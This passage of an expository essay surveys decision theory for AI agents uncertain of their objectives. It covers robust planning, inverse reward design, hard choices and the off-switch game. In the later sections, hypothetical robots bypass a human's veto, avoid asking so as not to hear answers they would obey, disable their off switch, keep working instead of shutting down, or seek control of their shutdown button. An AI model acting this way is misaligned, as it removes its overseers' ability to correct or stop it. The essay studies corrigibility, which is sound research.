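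An uncertain ordering contains no scores, so it needs no common scale. Eckersley suggests that an agent could take the act most likely to be best if that probability exceeds the runner-up's by some margin, and otherwise ask a person. The firefighting robot would go left under this rule. But the rule ignores stakes, so if the margin were large enough, the agent would take the favoured act even if it were a catastrophe under the less likely ranking.

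### Planning for the worst reward function

Engineers usually model a machine's choices as a Markov decision process. In each round, the machine's act earns a reward and moves the environment to a new state with a certain probability. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) analyses the case where these probabilities are known but the reward function could be any member of a set. The machine looks for the policy with the highest total reward under the worst function in the set, which requires no credences about which function is correct.

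For any fixed policy, the total is a weighted sum:

total reward = sum over conditions and acts of (how often the policy takes the act in that condition × the reward for doing so)

The frequencies give less weight to later rounds and do not depend on the reward function. If the set of reward functions is finite, a computer can therefore find the policy with the best worst-case result by linear programming, a fast standard method.

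The best policy may have to randomise. In Grand-Clément's example, the environment has one condition and the machine has two acts. Under one reward function, the first act gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. Under the other, the rewards are reversed. The machine should choose each act with probability ½, just as the farmer should divide his field evenly between the seasonal crops. If each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, this policy guarantees an expected total reward of 5.

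Grand-Clément assumes that the machine does not see its rewards. If it did, after one round it would learn which function was true, and it could achieve an expected total of 9.5. That advantage disappears if the set also includes the average of the two functions. Under the average, both acts give a reward of 0.5 in every round, so the total is 5 whatever the machine does.

The equal split also depends on the units. If the second function's highest score is 10 instead of 1, the maximin policy, which has the best worst case, chooses the first act ten times out of eleven. The minimax regret policy, which minimises the largest regret, chooses it only once in eleven times. Maximin favours the objective with the smaller numbers because its low scores are the worst case, while minimax regret favours the objective with the larger numbers because neglecting it produces the largest shortfall.

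### Minimax regret over several reward functions

Minimax regret can be much harder to compute. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, consider a finite list of models that may differ in both rewards and transition probabilities. They prove that it is NP-hard to find the best policy among those that cannot randomise or depend on past events. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, report a 2009 proof that minimising the largest regret is NP-hard when rewards are uncertain.

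The machine can avoid this difficulty when the list of reward functions is short, the transition probabilities are known and it can randomise. It can first calculate the highest possible total reward under each function, then use linear programming to find the policy whose largest shortfall from those totals is smallest.

Lutz and colleagues mainly consider agents that learn the true model just before acting but have to prepare their policies earlier. For example, a rescue team might train for several possible layouts of a disaster area. In their experiments, regret always fell most when the agent prepared two policies instead of one, often to near zero. The farm manager could similarly prepare for both X and Y while she waits for her employer to reply.

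### Treating a written reward as evidence

An agent can also try to work out which objective its designers meant. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that a robot should treat the reward function it receives as evidence about the true one. (Hadfield-Menell and some of the same colleagues also devised the off-switch game, a model of whether a robot unsure of its objective would let a person switch it off.) They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

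P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

The number β represents how good the designer is at this task. The robot uses this formula and a prior to calculate a credence for each possible true reward.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot whose designer wants it to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt, but the real terrain also contains lava, which she forgot to penalise. If the robot takes her reward function literally, it may drive straight through the lava. If it uses inverse reward design, it can infer that a heavy penalty for lava would not have changed its behaviour on the training maps, so it cannot tell from the missing penalty whether she minds lava.

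That uncertainty has no effect if the robot maximises expected reward, because this is equivalent to planning with the average of the possible reward functions. In *Moral uncertainty*, Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a utility function that depends on how a coin landed in a sealed box that has since been destroyed. An agent that can never find out how the coin landed behaves as if it had one fixed utility function. Both points assume that the agent maximises expected utility, so neither applies to a farm manager who chooses the hardy crop by maximin.

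Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their robot draw a sample of reward functions from its credences and choose the path with the best worst case across the sample. In simulations, it entered lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward, even when it had no direct way to recognise lava. But the method also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The method ignores how probable each function in the sample is, and adding functions to the sample can lower a path's worst case but never raise it.

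Later methods mostly gather better evidence about the true reward or correct the written one. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward function for each training environment, and the robot infers a single true reward from all of them. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), people compare the behaviour a written reward produces with that of a reference policy, and the method then corrects the reward only where it was wrongly high. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes that a machine should learn less from a reward where that reward is likely to be badly wrong.

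### Wang on hard choices

These methods assume there is a true objective to find. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) considers agents that have several objectives and no correct exchange rate between them. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a student must either join the Free French forces or stay with his elderly mother. He might know exactly what would follow from each choice and still find neither better. The choices are not equally good either, because a slight increase in what he could contribute to the war would not make joining better. Wang calls such options incommensurable and argues that current AI agents cannot recognise them because these agents are optimisers.

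The argument covers two kinds of optimisation. One kind of agent weights its objectives and combines them into a single score. Two scores are always either equal or unequal, so this agent can never find two options incommensurable. The other kind lists the Pareto-optimal options, those where no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. But this list can include options that are easy to compare, such as preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, if enjoying cake is one of the objectives. It can also include options that are exactly equal in value.

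Wang's suggested remedy is to give an agent several reward models with slightly different weights. If the same option scores highest on every model, the agent prefers it. If the highest-scoring option differs between models, the choice is hard. Suppose the farm manager gives income a weight w and soil a weight 1 − w, using the original units. X scores 2 + 8w and Y scores 4, so X is better if w is above 0.25. If she considers any weight from 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable, her choice is hard, and adding 0.1 to both of X's scores does not change that.

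This is the same comparison as in maximality, with a set of weights in place of a credal set. Wang's argument therefore applies to agents that reduce everything to one score or stop at a Pareto list, not to every agent that uses mathematics to choose. Wang distinguishes the proposal from planning under uncertainty, which assumes that one set of weights is correct. The calculation can be the same in both cases, but what the agent should do next differs. If the manager doesn't know what her employer wants, she can write to him, but Sartre's student has nobody to ask, and no further fact would give him the answer.

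An agent may recognise a hard choice and still be unable to resolve it, which for Wang means coming to prefer one option through deliberation. People can do this by reconsidering what they care about, but Wang knows of no technology that lets machines revise their objectives similarly, and doubts that such a technology would be safe. Without one, a machine can pass the decision to a person or pick arbitrarily. Handing over control could be dangerous in a moving car, and tossing a coin seems more appropriate for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona than for the student's decision.

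Song and Marrero show how a machine can leave part of a decision to people. Their method recommends several acts at each stage and guarantees that no sequence of choices among them loses more than a set amount under any plausible model. They applied it to blood-pressure treatment, limiting the loss to 0.03 years of healthy life, or about 11 days. Roughly 32 million American adults have more than one admissible treatment, and the method could offer alternatives to 93.6 per cent of them. Doctors and patients could then choose using preferences that the model leaves out.

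### Acting without credences over objectives

An agent with no credences over its objectives can still act. It can use maximin or minimax regret if the objectives share a common scale, and otherwise it can use maximality and pick among the permitted acts. A partial ordering that does not rank two options prevents an agent from acting only if the agent must rank one above the other first. Eckersley describes an agent with two unranked options as "left torn and unable to act", but he also suggests that it could choose at random, ask for supervision or look for a clearly better option.

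The agent needs a limited list of objectives. For any reward function, there is an opposite one that reverses every ranking. If the list includes both, no act is better than another under every objective, and maximality permits everything. The farm manager avoids this because she assumes that her employer does not want the soil ruined or the income lost. Without credences, she cannot treat such an aim as unlikely, so she must either leave it off the list or let it count as much as any other.

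The list also depends on how the agent describes the world, and if that description is too limited, every objective on the list could be wrong. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes, like the original method, that rewards are weighted sums of features chosen or learned in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if their robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those values would represent what the designer wanted.

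The agent must also use some decision rule, and it may be unsure which rule is right. The manager could adopt a further rule for choosing between maximin and minimax regret, but she might be unsure about that rule too. At some point she has to apply a rule without using another rule to choose it. She can do so without believing it is correct, just as she can sow a permissible crop without believing it is the best.

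## Whether uncertainty about its objective makes an agent defer

An agent that does not know what someone wants can often ask. The farm manager can write to her employer before she chooses between income and soil, and a machine can propose an act and wait for an answer. Some AI researchers therefore hope that a machine unsure of its objective would let people overrule it, even by switching it off. Their argument assumes that the machine maximizes expected utility, and it is less clear what a machine with imprecise credences would do.

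### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled the question as a game between a robot and a human. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility, but it does not know how much utility, U, a certain act would bring her. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
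- It can defer, by proposing the act and waiting. The human then either allows the act, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) illustrates the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The table shows Russell's version and one in which Rob is more confident. In both, Rob treats every utility in the range as equally likely, and Alice approves the booking exactly when she would benefit from it.

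| Possible utility of the hotel | Probability that Alice wants it | Value of booking | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.6 × 30 = 18 |
| −10 to 90 | 0.9 | 40 | 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 |

Deferring beats booking by the expected loss that Alice's veto prevents. When the range is −40 to 60, she has a 40 per cent chance of disliking the hotel, at an average loss of 20, so her veto is worth 8. When Rob is more confident, with a 10 per cent chance that she dislikes it and an average loss of 5, her veto is worth only 0.5, but Rob still does better to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could either help or harm the human.

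This result depends on a connection between Alice's decision and her utility. If the switch worked at random, with a 40 per cent chance of stopping the booking, deferring in Russell's version would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 10 from booking, so Rob would book. A robot that cannot learn more about its objective can maximise the average of the possible reward functions, but Rob can learn more from Alice's answer.

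Uncertainty matters most when the human can make mistakes. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by asking and loses whenever the human decides wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also analyse a human who errs mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then:

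gain from deferring = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here r is the average rate at which the human's probability of approving rises with U, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The gain is how much deferring improves on the better of acting and switching off. A larger variance favours deferring, while a strong expectation of benefit or harm counts against it.

In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched its evidence, so designers cannot solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. Excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more acts to choose from. The model also assumes that the robot's only source of information is the human's decision. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, a robot with another source might disable its off switch, find out what the human wants, and then decide whether to act.

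### Good's theorem

The robot's reason for asking resembles a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good proved that an agent cannot expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing:

average, over the possible findings, of the best expected utility after each finding ≥ best expected utility without looking

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

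Suppose a farmer thinks a wet and a dry season equally likely, and a free forecast is right 80 per cent of the time in either case. Without the forecast, each seasonal crop has an expected utility of 10. With it, he can sow whichever crop suits the predicted season, which raises his expected utility to 0.8 × 20 = 16. If no forecast would change his choice, seeing it doesn't change his expected utility.

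Good assumed that the agent maximises expected utility, both now and after the finding, and is certain to update by conditionalisation. An agent conditionalises on a finding when it adopts the credences it previously had on the supposition that the finding was true. The evidence must also be free, meaning that looking at it cannot change the available acts or how good their outcomes are. Learning how a novel ends, for example, is not free for someone who wants to enjoy the suspense. Neth adds that Rob's question might itself change what Alice wants.

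Neth doubts that real machines would meet the assumption about updating. Exact conditionalisation is NP-hard in general, so a machine would often have to approximate it. A machine that knew this could not be certain of updating correctly. In some situations, even a small chance of updating badly makes it rational to refuse free information.

### How imprecise credences can make information unwelcome

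Imprecise credences raise a different problem, because learning something can make a precise credence very imprecise. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and covered it. An agent can take a bet that wins 10 if the coin landed heads and loses 8 if tails. Her credence in heads is exactly 0.5, so the bet has an expected utility of 5 − 4 = 1.

Before she decides, she can learn for free whether the coin "matches" a proposition Q, about which she knows nothing. It matches if it landed heads and Q is true, or if it landed tails and Q is false. Her credence in Q runs from 0 to 1, and she is sure that the toss had nothing to do with Q. If q is the probability of Q under one function in her credal set, then:

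p(heads, given a match) = 0.5q ÷ [0.5q + 0.5(1 − q)] = q

If she learns that the coin matches, her credence in heads therefore spreads from 0.5 to the whole range between 0 and 1. The same happens if she learns that it does not match, since the probability of heads is then 1 − q. Philosophers call this dilation.

Under Γ-maximin, which ranks acts by their lowest expected utility, she takes the bet if she does not look. If she looks, the bet's lowest expected utility falls to −8 whatever she learns, so she declines it and gets 0. Anticipating this, she would refuse the information and even pay any amount less than 1 to avoid it. Elga had this kind of behaviour in mind when he objected that Γ-maximin sometimes requires people to pay for ignorance.

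A sensible person could look and then bet anyway, which is worth 1 under every function in her credal set. An agent who applies Γ-maximin again after looking cannot rely on herself to do that. She has the same problem as the farmer who would benefit from planning to accept whichever improved crop he is offered, but would reject the crop when offered it.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, derive the same result from a bet on a marble drawn from one of two urns. They hold that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, but they keep imprecise credences. They favour a permissive rule like maximality, and prove that it never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes permits her to.

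### Imprecise credences in the off-switch game

Neth argues that a robot with imprecise credences might not defer, because it might not want to learn what people prefer. Designers might still want such robots, because they lack the evidence for precise probabilities or because many people are cautious about unknown probabilities. But in the basic game, imprecision alone does not give the robot a reason to avoid asking.

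If Alice never makes a mistake, deferring yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, so it is at least as good as booking or switching off in every state. Every function in Rob's credal set therefore gives deferring at least as high an expected utility as either alternative, and maximality and Γ-maximin both permit it. They may also permit another option. For example, if one function assigns probability 1 to Alice disliking the hotel, deferring and switching off each have a lowest expected utility of 0, so Γ-maximin permits both.

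To defer, Rob needs to believe that Alice will answer correctly, but it does not need credences about what she wants. Suppose all it knows about the hotel's utility is that it is between −40 and 60. Maximin rules out booking, because its worst outcome is −40, and permits either deferring or switching off. Minimax regret requires deferring, because deferring always does as well as the best option.

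Unlike a reliable answer from Alice in the basic game, learning about a match in the coin example does not tell the agent which choice is better. After hearing Alice's reliable answer, Rob would do as she said even if he were free to choose again. The information could be unwelcome only if her answer left him unsure what to do.

This could happen in a contrived case. Suppose the hotel is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to Alice, and she replies in a language that Rob does not understand. If the hotel's clerk understands her and carries out her decision, deferring is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, compared with 1 for booking at once. But if Rob has to interpret her reply and choose again, its credence that she wants the hotel could spread from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Under Γ-maximin, Rob would then do nothing, which is worth 0. Booking at once is worth more, so Rob would book without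 asking.

### When Alice makes mistakes

Neth's more worrying case needs no strange language, only a small chance that Alice gives the wrong answer. She might misspeak, lie or deceive herself about what she wants. Suppose that, whether or not she wants the hotel, she gives the wrong answer with probability e. If its utility is between −10 and 90, then:

EU(defer) = 0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e

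Booking is worth 40, so if Rob has precise credences, it books without asking when e is above about 1.2 per cent. If its credences are imprecise and e could be anything from 0 to 5 per cent, deferring is worth between 38.45 and 40.5. Maximality then permits Rob to book or to defer, while Γ-maximin requires it to book.

Neth points out that a robot that can choose again after hearing Alice's answer may have no objection to listening to her and still ignore what she says. With a precise error rate of 2 per cent, for example, Rob would book the hotel even after Alice refused. Her refusal would leave about a 16 per cent chance that she really wanted it, and booking would still have an expected utility of about 2.8.

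If Alice's error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5 per cent, a Rob that uses Γ-maximin would obey a refusal, because booking after she refuses has an expected utility of −5 if she never errs. But before Rob asks, the lowest expected utility of asking and obeying is 38.45, compared with 40 for booking without asking. Rob would therefore book without asking, partly to avoid hearing an answer that it would obey. This is a real case of refusing free information in the off-switch game, and it requires both a fallible human and a robot that chooses again after hearing the answer.

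Imprecision about what Alice wants can make a cautious robot more willing to ask her, although imprecision about her reliability makes it less willing. In Russell's original version, where the utility runs from −40 to 60, deferring has an expected utility of 18 − 26e. With an error rate of 5 per cent, that is 16.7, compared with 10 for booking. Suppose Rob cannot tell which of the two utility ranges is right and includes both in its credal set. The lowest expected utility is then 16.7 for deferring and 10 for booking, so Γ-maximin requires Rob to defer.

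Neth's conclusion that nothing guarantees deference therefore holds, but more because of human error than because of imprecise credences. For any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident robot with precise credences will act without asking. One could reply that it sometimes should, as in the case of the toddler in the car. Neth accepts that such a robot may be rational given its prior probabilities, but points out that those may be badly wrong. The off-switch game was supposed to show that designers don't need to specify the right objective, because the robot would let them correct it. But if the robot's willingness to defer depends on its prior, they have to get the prior right instead.

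The stakes also matter. Neth imagines Rob considering a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot confident enough in the plan might carry it out without asking. Neth assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems follow decision rules such as expected utility maximisation, but notes that nothing in the architecture of current language models obviously corresponds to such a rule.

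### People who cannot rank their options

In the models so far, the human has a single utility function, even if she sometimes misreports it. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) also consider people who cannot rank two options. They criticise *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), an earlier attempt to make the game more rigorous, for treating an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility and for leaving out the robot's learning.

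In the model, the human sends the robot a list of her past choices, such as between two risotto recipes. The robot uses the list to estimate her utility function, then compares a new recipe with her usual one. It can cook the new recipe, cook the usual one or let her decide. She may make mistakes, especially when the two recipes are almost equally good to her.

| Human | Robot with no uncertainty about her utility | Robot with uncertainty |
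|---|---|---|
| Never errs | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the numbers |

Uncertainty is therefore necessary for a robot to defer to a fallible human, but it is not sufficient. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon's longer paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), tests this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 error-prone choices. A robot that used a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty made similar decisions to one another, even though some used much cruder approximations than others.

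A person might be unable to rank two recipes because she cannot taste the difference. Benavoli and colleagues let her say so, but deduct a small penalty for the indecisive answer. The results are similar. If the robot already knows her utilities, it never gains by deferring when the difference is too small for her to notice. The penalty makes deferring worse than not deferring, so this result depends partly on how the model scores indecision.

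A person may also have several objectives and no fixed exchange rate between them. The farm manager's employer cares about both income and soil. X is better for income, Y is better for soil, and X is better overall only if income has a weight above 0.25. If he has to choose, he might give income a weight of 0.2 one day and pick Y, and 0.3 another day and pick X.

A robot that assumes a person has a single utility function will treat these reversals as errors. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, under a model of this kind, a rational person with two utility functions looks like a fallible person with one, and the apparent errors are larger where the objectives conflict more. If the robot is also certain what the person's supposed single utility function is, it will never defer to him. They think this is a flaw in the usual way of training language models on human preferences, which makes people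 choose the better of two answers and does not let them say that the answers can't be compared.

Their remedy is to let people leave options unranked and have the robot learn several utility functions. The robot compares its own options by rules that correspond to maximality and E-admissibility, with utility functions in place of probabilities. Under these rules, deferring is never dominated if the human is rational, whether or not the robot is uncertain. If the human makes mistakes and the robot has no uncertainty, deferring is always dominated. If the human makes mistakes and the robot is uncertain, whether deferring is dominated again depends on the case.

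But an undominated option is only permissible, not required. Suppose the employer's current policy is Y and the robot considers switching to X. In the model, the employer keeps the status quo unless the new act is better, so asking him leads to Y, while acting without asking leads to X. Neither is better for both income and soil, so maximality permits the robot to bypass him. Benavoli and colleagues' decision rule lets a robot with incomparable options pick either one, so it does not imply their claim that such a robot remains undecided and takes no action. To keep the robot from acting, they would need a further assumption, such as Bewley's principle that one gives up the status quo only for something one prefers.

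The title's claim that safety requires incomplete preferences is also stronger than the proof supports. The proof shows only that forced choices stop a robot with no uncertainty from deferring. An uncertain robot might still defer to someone whose forced choices look like mistakes, just as it might defer to someone who really makes mistakes.

### The reply to Neth

Benavoli and colleagues answer several of Neth's objections. To the one about imprecise credences, they reply by distinguishing between how a robot learns and what it learns. A robot can use precise probabilities to learn that a person has imprecise credences or incomplete preferences. They are right, so designers can represent people's indecision without giving the robot imprecise credences of its own. But Neth questioned whether a robot with imprecise credences would defer, and their reply does not show that it would.

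They also prove that a person in their model has no incentive to lie, because the robot is trying to maximise her utility. This answers the worry about strategic lies when there is only one person, but not the worry about self-deception. They allow that someone who could foresee her own mistake might do better to mislead the robot, and that people might deceive a robot that serves several of them. It is still an open question how a machine should keep updating its beliefs over time, and what happens when the robot and the human disagree about the facts, which can make them favour different acts even if they want the same outcome.

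### Giving shutdown priority

A robot that defers only when it expects the person's answer to be useful may resist being switched off at other times. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose treating a shutdown instruction separately from the robot's other tasks. One way would be to add a fixed bonus for obeying. If the bonus is 50 and each task is worth 20, a robot with two tasks left would shut down, but one with three would keep working because it would gain 60.

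A larger bonus for obedience only raises the number of completed tasks needed to outweigh it, and an infinite bonus would make all obedient acts equally good. Benavoli and colleagues instead rank acts lexicographically, first by whether they obey the instruction and then by the tasks only to break ties, so no number of completed tasks can outweigh disobedience. Utilities with this feature are called non-Archimedean.

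With this ranking, the robot can obey a shutdown instruction without being uncertain about its objective, as long as it has a belief about which acts comply with the instruction. The model assumes that the person makes no mistakes about shutdown and that the effects of the instruction are clear. Benavoli and colleagues admit that strict priorities work less well when effects are uncertain. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that gave absolute priority to not killing might refuse to fetch coffee by car. Benavoli and colleagues also leave out how a robot's acts affect later decisions, although a robot might accept a worse outcome now to control its shutdown button later.
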